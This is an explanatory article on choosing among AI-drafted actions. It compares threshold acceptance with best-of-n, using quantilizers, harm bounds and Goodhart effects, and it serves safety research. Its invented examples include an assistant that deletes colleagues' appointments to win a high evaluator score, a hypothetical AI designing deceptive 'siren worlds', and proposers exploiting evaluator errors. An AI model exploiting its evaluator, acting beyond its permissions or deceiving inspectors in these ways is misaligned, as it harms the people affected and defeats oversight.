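# Accepting a good-enough AI action versus taking the top-scored one

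## Two ways to choose among candidate actions

An AI system can draft several candidate actions, such as replies, plans or pieces of code, and have a separate evaluator score them before it acts on one. Two simple rules for choosing among the candidates are discussed most. Under threshold acceptance, the system carries out a candidate if its score reaches a set mark. Under best-of-n, it draws a fixed number of candidates, n, and carries out the one that scores highest.

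An assistant has access to its user's e-mail and an office's shared calendars, and the user asks it to move Thursday's six-person meeting to some time next week. The assistant drafts five ways to do this, and an evaluator scores each from 0 to 100 based on the calendars and messages that would result. The numbers below are invented. The last column shows how good each draft really is, which is information no working system would have.

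| Draft | Action | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E-mail all six people and ask when they are free | 58 | 55 |
| 2 | Find three open slots and send round a poll | 74 | 70 |
| 3 | Book Monday at 7 a.m., the first slot open for everyone | 63 | 40 |
| 4 | Book Tuesday at 2 p.m., open for everyone, with a short note | 81 | 85 |
| 5 | Delete two colleagues' clashing appointments and book Wednesday at 10 a.m. | 93 | 5 |

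With a threshold of 70, the assistant stops at draft 2 and sends the poll without generating the other three drafts. Best-of-five generates and scores all five, then picks the one that deletes two people's appointments. That draft scored highest because it offered a convenient mid-morning slot with six free calendars, and the evaluator had no record of the deletions that made the slot available.

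Best-of-n does badly in this example, but the result depends on which drafts the assistant samples and in what order. If it had drawn only the first four drafts, best-of-four would have booked Tuesday at 2 p.m., a better result than the poll. If draft 5 had come first, threshold acceptance would have carried it out immediately, since its score of 93 is well above the threshold of 70.

### The terms and the two procedures

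The proposer is the model that drafts the candidates, and the base distribution gives the probability of each draft it could produce. The evaluator scores the drafts. It can be a person or a test suite, but in work on language models it is usually a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a number. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, note that this number may capture human preferences or measure correctness, as in mathematics and coding.

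An action's score is the rating the evaluator gives it, and its true value is how good it really is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls these the proxy reward and the true or gold reward, and treats every proxy as imperfect. If the two always agreed, the only reason to accept a good-enough action would be to avoid generating more candidates.

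Threshold acceptance runs like this:

1. Fix a threshold t, and a limit on the number of draws.
2. Draw one candidate from the proposer.
3. Have the evaluator score it.
4. If the score is t or higher, carry the candidate out and stop. Otherwise discard it and return to step 2.
5. If the draws run out, go to the fallback, such as abstaining or asking a person.

Best-of-n runs like this:

1. Fix a number n.
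2. Draw n candidates from the proposer, each independently of the others.
3. Have the evaluator score all of them.
4. Carry out the candidate with the highest score.

The acceptance rate, p, is the share of the proposer's candidates that reach the threshold. Taking the top-scored candidate involves no threshold, so it has no acceptance rate and no fallback. It always ends in an action, and Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, object that this action can be the least bad of several unacceptable options.

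Real systems often mix the two. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) describes pipelines that first apply a threshold, discarding every draft that a safety model scores below it, and then apply best-of-n, choosing the remaining draft that a reward model scores highest. If no drafts remain, the pipeline abstains.

### The first acceptable draft and a random acceptable draft

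Threshold acceptance seems to favour whatever comes early. It does not, so long as the draws are independent. Write π(y) for the chance that the proposer drafts action y on any one draw, and let A be the set of actions that reach the threshold, so that p is the sum of π(y) over A. For an acceptable action y to win on draw k, the first k − 1 draws must all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1), and then y must come up, with probability π(y). Adding this over all k gives

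P(y) = π(y) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = π(y) / p.

This is the proposer's own distribution with the unacceptable actions cut out and the rest scaled up to fill the gap.

The batch version instead draws n actions, discards those that fail, and picks one of the rest uniformly at random. Each remaining action is an independent draw that landed in A, so it follows π(y)/p, and a random pick that ignores what the actions are doesn't change that distribution. Capping the sequential version at n draws doesn't change it either. The sum then stops after n terms and equals π(y) × [1 − (1 − p)^n] / p. Dividing by the probability that at least one draw passes, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives π(y)/p again. Both versions return nothing with probability (1 − p)^n, but the sequential one tends to need fewer draws.

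So in the calendar example, the good outcome was luck. Three of the five drafts (2, 4 and 5) pass the threshold of 70, and if the drafts are shuffled, each of the three is equally likely to come up first. Threshold acceptance therefore deletes the appointments one time in three, while best-of-five deletes them every time.

"Random" here means random among samples, not among distinct actions, so if the proposer suggests the poll ten times as often as the Tuesday booking, the poll is ten times as likely to be chosen. A related rule, the quantilizer, also picks at random by the proposer's odds, but from a top fraction of options instead of everything above a fixed threshold. The equivalence can fail if the proposer revises its rejected drafts, or if the threshold drops as the search continues, because then the order of the drafts matters.

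### Where the ideas come from

The idea of settling for a good-enough option is much older than language models. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon sought to replace the all-knowing maximizer of economic theory with a chooser who has limited information and computing capacity. In his simplest version, a pay-off is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the boundary between the two is what psychologists called the aspiration level. For example, a person selling a house might regard $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon addressed the objection that any rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller then takes the first satisfactory offer. Simon named this strategy satisficing in a 1956 paper.

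Simon's aspiration level could also change, rising when satisfactory options were easy to find and falling when they were scarce. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, report that he later thought "best so far" summarized the idea better than "good enough". With a fixed threshold, both descriptions fit the chosen candidate, because the first one to reach the threshold scores higher than all the earlier ones.

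Simon's seller knows that a $16,000 offer is worth $16,000, and settles because searching is costly and the future is unknown. The same motive appears in one line of work on language models. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each draft as a box that costs something to open. If the distribution of scores is known, the best policy is to stop at the first score that reaches a level τ, set so that the expected gain above τ from one more draw equals the cost of that draw. Simon's appendix describes a similar rule, in which the acceptance price equals what the seller could expect by waiting. Kalayci and colleagues had to estimate τ as they went, and their method matched the scores of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer drafts on average. A threshold rule of this sort is still a form of maximizing, with the cost of drafting taken into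 account, and the paper's benchmark was the 99th percentile of each request's scores.

The safety argument for accepting a good-enough action rests on a different worry, that the scores themselves may be wrong. Research in Simon's tradition offers some support. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimization when the chooser knows every option, outcome and probability, but can do better when the chooser does not. Relying on an evaluator with unknown errors looks more like the second situation.

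Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a safety approach based on taking the top-rated action, in which "approval-directed" agents replace agents that pursue their own goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur that estimates how a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. When Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not actually be good. The hope is that failures would be mild. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would act carelessly rather than pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values.

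The rule still picks the action with the highest score, so a lot depends on how Hugh scores. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur drives across, because driving is the action most likely to get the 1. To make Arthur cautious, Hugh has to mark down risky actions or mark down a collapse very heavily. Christiano also saw that Hugh might rate an action highly because he did not understand it, and that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take that action. Christiano's remedy was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too, so that no part of Arthur searches for Hugh's mistakes.

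Best-of-n came out of engineering practice, and the papers usually cited for it date from 2020 and 2021. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, the method is popular because it is simple, it needs no extra training, and developers can add it to almost any model.

### The Goodhart effect

When people choose by a measure, the measure tends to stop tracking the thing it stood for. This is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who made the observation in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

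*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example of how taking the top-scored answer can go wrong. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so an evaluator trained on human judgments may learn to reward length. This does little harm among ordinary answers, but when a system picks the top-scored answer out of many, the answers get longer without getting better.

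Any score is part true value and part error, so selecting for a high score favors overrated candidates as well as good ones. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value. The more drafts a best-of-n system compares, the more likely it is to find one that the evaluator badly overrates. Threshold acceptance also selects on the score, so it has the same problem, which is worse when fewer candidates pass.

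El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The long answers are an example of the weak form, and draft 5 in the calendar case is an example of the strong form. In their analysis, which form appears depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, following Manheim and Garrabrant. The regressional kind is statistical. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get tall players, but height is only part of what makes a good player. In the extremal kind, hard selection reaches options unlike any on which the measure and the goal used to agree. The causal kind is the answer-length case, where the measured feature correlates with quality but does not produce it. The adversarial kind requires a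 proposer that actively tries to exploit the evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out the adversarial kind because the models of 2022 were too weak to attempt it, and warned that its results might not hold once models could.

### A rule around a model, or an agent that settles

Discussions of satisficing in AI often conflate two things. One is the loop described above, which the developer writes and which runs outside the model. The loop has no aims, the proposer may have no information about it, and it stops when a score meets a threshold. The other is an agent that is itself disposed to settle. It plans and chooses its actions to reach a set level of utility, and it is satisfied once it does. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post on such agents, describes one with a target of nine paperclips that is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has built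 ten. The post also claims that such an agent could easily turn itself into a maximizer, but this concerns an agent able to rewrite itself and does not obviously apply to a loop of code.

The definition of a satisficing agent doesn't specify what the agent does when it has two ways of meeting its goal, a question a commenter raised under the post. The outer rule does specify this. It picks among acceptable actions in proportion to how likely the proposer is to suggest them, so any mildness it has comes from the proposer. A random acceptable draft is probably sensible if the proposer mostly drafts sensible things. But if the proposer is itself an agent trying hard to achieve some goal, every draft may serve that goal, and relaxing the threshold doesn't prevent this.

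Kalayci and colleagues distinguish steering a model at the moment of use, which leaves its weights unchanged, from fine-tuning, which changes them so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A developer who has trained the proposer against the same evaluator has done part of the selecting before the first draft appears. The threshold rule then starts from a distribution that already leans towards the evaluator's mistakes.

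### What the designer has to decide

The designer of the calendar assistant has to decide how strongly it should select for high scores. Picking the best of 500 drafts is much stronger selection than picking the best of five, and a threshold of 92 is much stricter than one of 70. Of the five drafts above, only the one that deletes appointments passes 92. A threshold is also hard to set because the same score may mean different things for different requests. The designer must also decide what happens when no draft passes. The assistant could generate more drafts, lower the threshold, hand the request back to the user or do nothing, and each option has drawbacks.

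Drafts that pass the threshold can still go wrong. In a small test in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which applies Simon's idea to language models, GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses above a chosen harmlessness score to be harmless. That may be good enough for a chatbot's phrasing, but the designer of an assistant that can delete other people's appointments needs to know what the remaining drafts could do.

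## How strongly each rule selects

A developer can make either rule stricter, by raising n or the threshold, but it isn't obvious how best-of-50 compares with a threshold of 85. One common measure is the distance between what the system does and what it would have done by carrying out the proposer's first draft. If the drafts are independent, this distance has an exact formula under both rules.

### Percentiles, density ratios and KL divergence

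Evaluators use different scales, so it helps to replace each score with its rank. A draft's score percentile, u, is the share of the proposer's drafts for the same request that score lower. At u = 0.9, a draft beats 90% of what the proposer would write. If scores are continuous, so that two different drafts never tie, a single draft from the proposer is equally likely to land at any percentile. Khalaf and colleagues also use this scale and argue that it loses little generality. Both rules depend only on the order of the scores, so they select the same drafts on the percentile scale, provided the threshold is converted too. Similarly, doubling every score does not change which draft wins under best-of-n, as Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, or which drafts pass a threshold that is also doubled.

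A high percentile only means that the evaluator likes the draft. The calendar draft that deleted two colleagues' appointments ranked highest of the five.

An action's density ratio is how many times as likely the action is under the selection rule as under the proposer alone. A ratio of 1 means the rule leaves the action's probability unchanged, and a ratio of 0 means the rule never selects it. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of the natural logarithm of the density ratio over the actions the rule selects. It is 0 for a rule that changes nothing and log 10, or 2.30, for a rule under which every selected action has a ratio of 10. Developers like to keep the KL divergence small because, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, a small value suggests that the system keeps most of the original model's abilities.

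### Best-of-n

The best of n drafts lies at or below percentile u only if all n drafts do, and for independent drafts the chance of that is u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winning draft:

f(u) = n × u^(n−1).

The proposer's own density is 1 at every percentile, so f(u) is also the ratio of the two densities. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) derive the same expression in a worked example in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. With n = 10, the ratio for a median draft is 0.02, so best-of-10 selects it about fifty times less often than the proposer produces it. The ratio passes 1 at about the 77th percentile and reaches 3.9 at the 90th and 10 at the top score.

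Taking the top-scored of n drafts can make an action up to n times as likely as it is in a single draft, and never more, even when scores tie or the proposer has only a few possible drafts. An action can win only if it appears among the n drafts, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in one.

The average percentile of the winner is the integral of u × n × u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1), or 90.9% for ten drafts. This is also the winner's chance of outscoring one fresh draft from the proposer. Beirami and colleagues call that chance the win rate and prove that it is at most n/(n+1) in general.

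For the KL divergence, the logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n−1) × log u. The average of log u over the winning drafts is −1/n, so the total is

log n − (n−1)/n.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 at n = 10. Much of the literature treated this formula as exact for any model, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 1 and the other 0. Best-of-n returns the worse output only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. The better output started at 50%, so no rule can make it more than twice as likely. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

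The formula is accurate when the proposer rarely produces the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues bound the error at 2n(n−1)δ. For ten drafts of an e-mail, where no exact text has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being written, the error is under 0.0002. For an assistant that chooses among a dozen free calendar slots, the formula can badly overstate the distance.

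### Threshold acceptance

Threshold acceptance selects each acceptable action y with probability π(y)/p, as derived in the previous section, so the density ratio is 1/p for every action that passes and zero for every action that fails. The chosen action is equally likely to fall anywhere between percentile 1 − p and the top, so its average percentile is 1 − p/2. Because every selected action has the same ratio, the KL divergence is log(1/p), which is exact even when the proposer has only two possible outputs.

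Each draft passes with probability p, so without a limit on drafts the rule needs 1/p of them on average. Halving p doubles the average number of drafts and adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on applying such rules to language models, considers this inefficient, because the number of drafts grows in proportion to 1/p while the gain grows only with its logarithm. Best-of-n has the same problem, because it needs n drafts and its KL divergence grows with log n.

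### Best-of-10 against the top tenth

Suppose one developer uses best-of-10 and another sets a threshold that one draft in ten passes.

| | Best-of-10 | Threshold with p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts needed | 10 | 10 on average |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Average percentile of the chosen action | 90.9 | 95 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| Chosen actions below the 90th percentile | 35% | none |

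The threshold rule selects more strongly than best-of-10 on both averages, with the same average number of drafts. The last row shows why. A batch of ten drafts has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of containing nothing above the 90th percentile. Best-of-10 then returns the best draft from a poor batch, while the threshold rule keeps drawing. The drawback of the threshold rule is an unpredictable wait. It finishes within seven drafts about half the time, but about one run in twenty takes more than 28.

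The threshold rule can select more strongly than best-of-n, and by these averages it does when p is 1/n. For large n, its average percentile then falls short of 100 by about half as much as best-of-n's does, and its KL divergence is nearly one nat higher.

The threshold looks better when both rules must reach the same average score rank. A threshold that passes the top 18% of drafts has an average percentile of 90.9, the same as best-of-10. It needs 5.5 drafts on average instead of ten, and its largest density ratio is 5.5 instead of 10. Its KL divergence is still higher, at 1.70 against 1.40, so which rule is gentler depends on whether one measures by the largest density ratio or by KL divergence.

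### A rare action with the top score

Suppose one draft in 10,000 is catastrophic, such as wiping a shared calendar to make room for a meeting, and the evaluator gives it the highest score. Best-of-n carries it out whenever it appears in the batch, which has probability 1 − 0.9999^n. Threshold acceptance carries it out with probability 0.0001/p. The table gives these probabilities as shares of the actions each rule carries out.

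| n | Best-of-n | Threshold with p = 1/n | Threshold with p = 0.1 and at most n draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 0.1% |

The large values of n are realistic. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) notes that best-of-n may need as many as 10,000 drafts to compete with methods that retrain the model.

The two rules differ most in the last column. In best-of-n, the number of drafts determines how strongly the rule selects, so a developer who gets a hundred times more computing power and uses it for drafts also selects a hundred times harder, perhaps without meaning to. With a fixed p, extra draws only make it less likely that the system ends up with nothing to carry out.

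The third column shows the danger of a strict threshold. If only one draft in 10,000 passes and that draft is the catastrophe, the system produces the catastrophe every time it acts. When p is 1/n, the threshold rule is the more dangerous of the two rules. The gap is negligible in the first two rows, then grows to about half a percentage point at n = 1,000 and about 37 points at n = 10,000.

### The harm bound

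All of these numbers obey one inequality. Let B be the set of bad actions, and let b be their base rate, the chance that a single draft from the proposer belongs to B. Write r(y) for the density ratio of action y and R for the largest ratio under the rule. The rule selects y with probability r(y) × π(y), so

P(bad action) = Σ r(y) × π(y) ≤ R × Σ π(y) = R × b,

where both sums run over the actions in B. The proof uses nothing about the evaluator. The evaluator may be careless or biased, or may even prefer bad actions, and the chance of selecting one still cannot exceed R times the base rate. For best-of-n the limit is n × b, and for threshold acceptance it is b/p.

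The same argument works for costs. Multiplying each term by a nonnegative cost shows that the average cost under the rule is at most R times the average cost under the proposer.

How close a rule comes to its limit depends on the evaluator. Under threshold acceptance, the chance of a bad action is b × (share of bad actions that pass) / p. If the evaluator passes bad actions less often than it passes drafts in general, selection reduces harm. Suppose 1% of drafts are bad, the evaluator passes 1% of bad drafts, and p is 0.1. Then the chance of a bad action falls from 1% to 0.1%. If p is 0.001 and the evaluator still passes 1% of bad drafts, the chance rises to 10%. A stricter threshold helps only if the share of bad actions that pass shrinks faster than p does, which is a demanding condition when the evaluator's errors are the main concern.

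Limiting the number of draws adds some protection. If the system stops after k draws, the chance that it carries out a given action y is π(y) × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / p, which is at most k × π(y). With p = 0.001 and at most ten draws, the catastrophe from the table happens on only about 0.1% of requests. But 99% of requests end with no action, and a tenth of the actions taken on the other 1% are catastrophes. If users resend refused requests, they in effect get more draws, and the protection weakens.

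Best-of-n has the advantage that its ratio never exceeds n on any request. But fixing a threshold score doesn't fix p, which varies by request. A threshold of 80 might pass 40% of drafts for an easy request, making the largest ratio 2.5, and only one draft in 2,000 for a hard one, making the largest ratio 2,000. The limit b/p is therefore useful only to someone who knows p for the request at hand. The section on setting the threshold explains how to estimate p.

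### Why the largest ratio matters more than the average

Papers on language models usually report the KL divergence, which is the wrong measure for predicting harm. Because it is an average, a rule can keep it low while making one terrible action much more likely.

A system could carry out the proposer's first draft 99% of the time and the catastrophe from the table the other 1%. The catastrophe's density ratio would be about 100, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.036 nats, because the system almost always does what the proposer would have done. Best-of-10's KL divergence is more than thirty times as large, yet it is a tenth as likely to carry out the catastrophe.

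The problem also appears in training. Developers often fine-tune a model to raise its scores while penalizing KL divergence from the original. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligibly so, some models can earn arbitrarily high scores despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original. Making a wildly overrated output slightly more likely can raise the average score a great deal while adding little KL divergence. The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, but they warned that future sources of scores might not be.

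Best-of-n and threshold acceptance are less exposed to this because they use only the order of the scores. An output that scores a million has the same rank as one that barely beats the rest, so best-of-n still multiplies its probability by at most n. The output can still be as harmful as any other.

If one wants to limit the KL divergence, best-of-n is a good choice. Under a KL limit, the rule with the highest average score reweights each output by an exponential of its score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar proved that best-of-n comes close to this rule for long outputs, if n grows exponentially with length and the score is a sum of contributions from neighboring tokens (the word fragments a model writes). The threshold rule does worse under a KL limit. To match best-of-10's KL divergence of 1.40, it has to pass about a quarter of all drafts, and its average percentile is then 87.7, compared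 with 90.9 for best-of-10. If one limits the largest ratio instead, the threshold rule does better than best-of-n, and no other rule can beat it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that maximize. A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a way to rank the actions. It takes the top-ranked fraction q of the base distribution and picks an action from it at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests a base distribution of actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take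 each one.

Threshold acceptance is a quantilizer with q = p. The actions that reach the threshold are exactly the top p share of the proposer's distribution, and the rule picks among them in proportion to their probability under the proposer. The only difference is that a quantilizer fixes the share, while threshold acceptance fixes the minimum score.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that developers could build a quantilizer by sampling 1/q times and returning the top output, which is best-of-n with n = 1/q. This only approximates a quantilizer, because best-of-10 returns an output from outside the top tenth 35% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 never does.

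A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers ties. So a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the average harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. This is the earlier harm bound with R = 1/q.

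Taylor also proved that, among rules that make no action more than R times as likely as the proposer does, a quantilizer with q = 1/R gets the highest expected score. It gives the top-scoring action R times its base probability, then does the same for each next action down until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens after the top 1/R of the proposer's distribution. Any other rule within the limit gives some high-scoring actions less than R times their base probability and puts the difference on lower-scoring ones, so moving that probability back up can only raise the average.

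Best-of-10 makes no action more than ten times likelier, so the threshold that passes the top tenth of drafts must do at least as well on any scale that keeps the order of the scores. This is why the threshold got 95 in the comparison above and best-of-10 got 90.9. "Good enough" is a slightly misleading description of the threshold rule, because no other rule selects more strongly for high scores without making some action more than ten times likelier.

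The largest ratio in particular should be limited because we don't know which actions are harmful. *When to use quantilization* models this as a contest with an adversary. If a rule makes some action far likelier than the base distribution does, the adversary can put all the hidden harm on that action, which barely raises the base distribution's average harm but greatly raises the rule's. Maximizing the score minus a penalty for unusual actions, a popular compromise, fails for the same reason. The agent still tends to take a single action every time, and that action may have had almost no chance under the base distribution.

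A similar result holds for scores. If the evaluator never underrates an action and overrates the proposer's drafts by k points on average, then the average true value under a quantilizer is at least its average score minus k/q. To use invented figures, suppose k is half a point on a 100-point scale, the top tenth of drafts averages 85 points, and the top hundredth averages 92. The guaranteed average true value is then 80 for the top tenth but only 42 for the top hundredth. Choosing from the top hundredth might do better in practice, but someone who knows nothing about where the overrating occurs can't count on it. *Another view of quantilizers* considers a chooser who may also do nothing, and who faces the worst errors consistent with a given average. For this chooser, the best policy is a quantilizer for some q, used only if its guaranteed value is above zero.

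### What the bound assumes

The harm bound multiplies the base rate by the number of drafts, so it is small only if the base rate is small. The example above assumed a base rate of one in 10,000, which a developer would have to check. If someone inspects 1,000 drafts and finds no catastrophe, the base rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That gives a limit of 3% for best-of-10 and a meaningless limit above 100% for best-of-1,000. Supporting a base rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 drafts with no catastrophe, all read by someone who would recognize one. The base rate also varies by request. An assistant might almost never draft a deletion when it schedules meetings, but draft one quite often when a user asks it to clear up old entries.

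The proposer must also be the one the developer measured. Fine-tuning it or rewriting its instructions gives it a new base rate, and the density ratio does not reflect the change because it compares the selected actions with the new proposer's drafts. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model trained on human text and instructed to answer as a good person with a given task. The model might imitate someone who only believes he is good. Adding that this person is extremely capable should produce stronger plans, but it also raises the odds of a harmful one before any selection begins. The larger risk, according to the post, is that sampling very many drafts would eventually produce one in which the model imitates a deceptive AI. A commenter replied that the loss of safety from filtering is probably minor compared with the danger that the original distribution was never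 safe.

The bound does not apply to a system that edits its chosen draft before acting. The proposer might never have produced the edited action, in which case its base probability is zero and the ratio is not finite. Carey proves that no guarantee holds for such a system. The bound also covers only one decision at a time. The section on agents that become maximizers discusses harms that build up over many decisions.

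The guarantee about true value also requires that the evaluator not underrate actions by much, because hidden benefits can mask hidden harms. Suppose that one ordinary action in a hundred turns out far better than its score and another one in a hundred equally far worse. The average error is then zero, so the proposer looks safe, but a quantilizer might keep all the bad surprises and none of the good ones. MIRI's announcement also mentions this weakness, saying that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey's theorem allows for underrating of up to c points and subtracts a further c × (1 − q)/q from the guarantee. If instead the hidden benefits have no limit but the hidden losses do, Carey found that either plain imitation or plain maximizing gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

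Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the proxy score rewards the wrong thing. In one, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, although the real aim was to keep moving. The quantilizers imitated only the top-scoring share of human demonstrations. They beat agents trained to maximize the proxy in all three tasks, although the theory did not guarantee this. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, and the more lenient quantilizers did about the same as that agent. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. One of those was a pinball game, the only task that met the theorem's condition on hidden benefits.

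## The case for accepting any action that is good enough

Limiting the density ratio limits how much more likely a rule can make any bad action, but it doesn't show that the top-scored action is bad. If the highest scores usually went to the best actions, a developer who settled for less would give up quality for little benefit. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) that the very highest scores tend to go to options that are good at impressing the evaluator, and that a random acceptable option is safer.

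### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong's options are whole futures for humanity, and his evaluator is a person who inspects them. He starts with an evil superintelligent AI that people have locked down so that it can only design possible futures and show them to the inspector, each with an accurate plan for bringing it about. If the inspector approves a future, it happens. The AI can do harm only through its choice of what to show, so it designs a siren world, a future that looks irresistibly attractive and hides terrible suffering. Even thorough checks are much simpler than a whole world, so the AI can satisfy all of them and put the suffering where none of them reaches.

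The same problem can arise without an evil AI. If an evil AI could have designed such a future, that future is already among the possible ones. Searching them all for the one the inspector rates highest could therefore find it, even though nobody intended any harm.

A siren world has to contain both the suffering and the machinery that hides it, so genuinely good futures may well be more common. Armstrong grants this, but he thinks good futures also compete with what he calls marketing worlds. Everything in a marketing world serves to impress the inspector, and the badness is a side effect that nobody deliberately hid. He imagines two superintelligences competing to present the better-looking world. One has a population of independent, happy people whom it mostly leaves alone, and the other has puppets whose every word and expression it controls. The puppets should do better on any test of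 how happy people appear.

Adding checks doesn't remove the problem. If automated tests and then a quick human review follow a summary score, the search finds whatever gets past all three. Draft 5 in the calendar example is a small-scale marketing world.

Siren and marketing worlds are rare because they have to meet very specific requirements. They still win a ranking because only one has to come top. But ordinary decent futures far outnumber them among those an inspector would merely call pretty good, so a random pick from that group is probably decent.

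### Searching less, or stopping early

Armstrong also considered keeping the ranking but limiting the search. The best of a thousand random futures is very unlikely to be a siren world, but it is also unlikely to be good. He guessed that finding good futures would take a search of at least a trillion, and a larger search is also more likely to find a siren or marketing world. A commenter called Lumifer suggested taking the first acceptable future instead, which is threshold acceptance, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own proposal.

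Armstrong illustrated this in the comments with made-up figures. Suppose one future in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. If someone searches 10^102 futures and takes the top one, they will almost certainly find something acceptable, with a chance of about 10^−18 of ending up with a siren. If they search 10^120, that chance rises to 63%. If they take the first future that passes, it is about 10^−20, however long the search goes on. This low risk depends on bad options being rare among those that pass. One commenter doubted that they would be, a problem discussed in the section on what to do when no candidate is good enough.

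He also suggested searching only futures that could realistically happen. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on each of 25 AI systems, lead to about 33 million futures. A set that small is unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the AI systems is itself trying to win the inspector's approval. Because the decisions matter, the set probably includes an acceptable future.

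### Is the top option worse than a random acceptable one?

The main objection came from a commenter in the same thread. Call the true value of a future A and the inspector's score B. When the threshold on B is low, raising it also raises the average of A. At some point B stops tracking A, and a higher threshold may even exclude the future with the highest A. The commenter accepted this, but pointed out that it only shows that the top-scored future isn't the best one, not that it is worse than a random future that passes a lower threshold, since lowering the threshold lets in worse futures as well as better ones. If A and B are unrelated among the acceptable futures, the top-scored one is as good on average as a random one. If B is still the best available estimate of A, the top-scored one is the better bet.

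This is a good objection, and Armstrong doesn't answer it in his post. He needs a reason for the top of B to be in a low part of A, and the replies in the thread include several.

Armstrong replied that goals compete for resources. A world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples, because every field that could grow apples grows bananas. Another commenter objected that the things people value usually come together. An engineer who designs a car for speed and fuel economy gets an aerodynamic car without aiming for one, and a society with good education and little poverty will probably have less crime too. Armstrong answered that appearances are an exception, because the more control an AI has over how people look and behave, the better it can make their world look. A search for the best-looking world will therefore tend to sacrifice their liberty.

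Another commenter suggested that the link between seeming good and being good weakens at high scores. Across all futures, the two go together. Among futures that already seem excellent, real improvements are hard to find, but exploiting a bias in the inspector is about as easy as before, so a growing share of each further gain in score comes from exploiting biases. The commenter acknowledged that the top-scored future might still be very good.

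The objector also found an assumption that would rescue Armstrong's conclusion and that matters a lot for real systems. The random pick may be weighted by how plausible each future is, rather than uniform over all conceivable futures. People bring about futures they want, so plausible futures already reflect human preferences, including ones the score leaves out. A search for the top score ignores this information. In an AI system, the proposer plays the same role as this weighting if people's ordinary behavior has shaped what it drafts, but on this account the low threshold does not help by itself.

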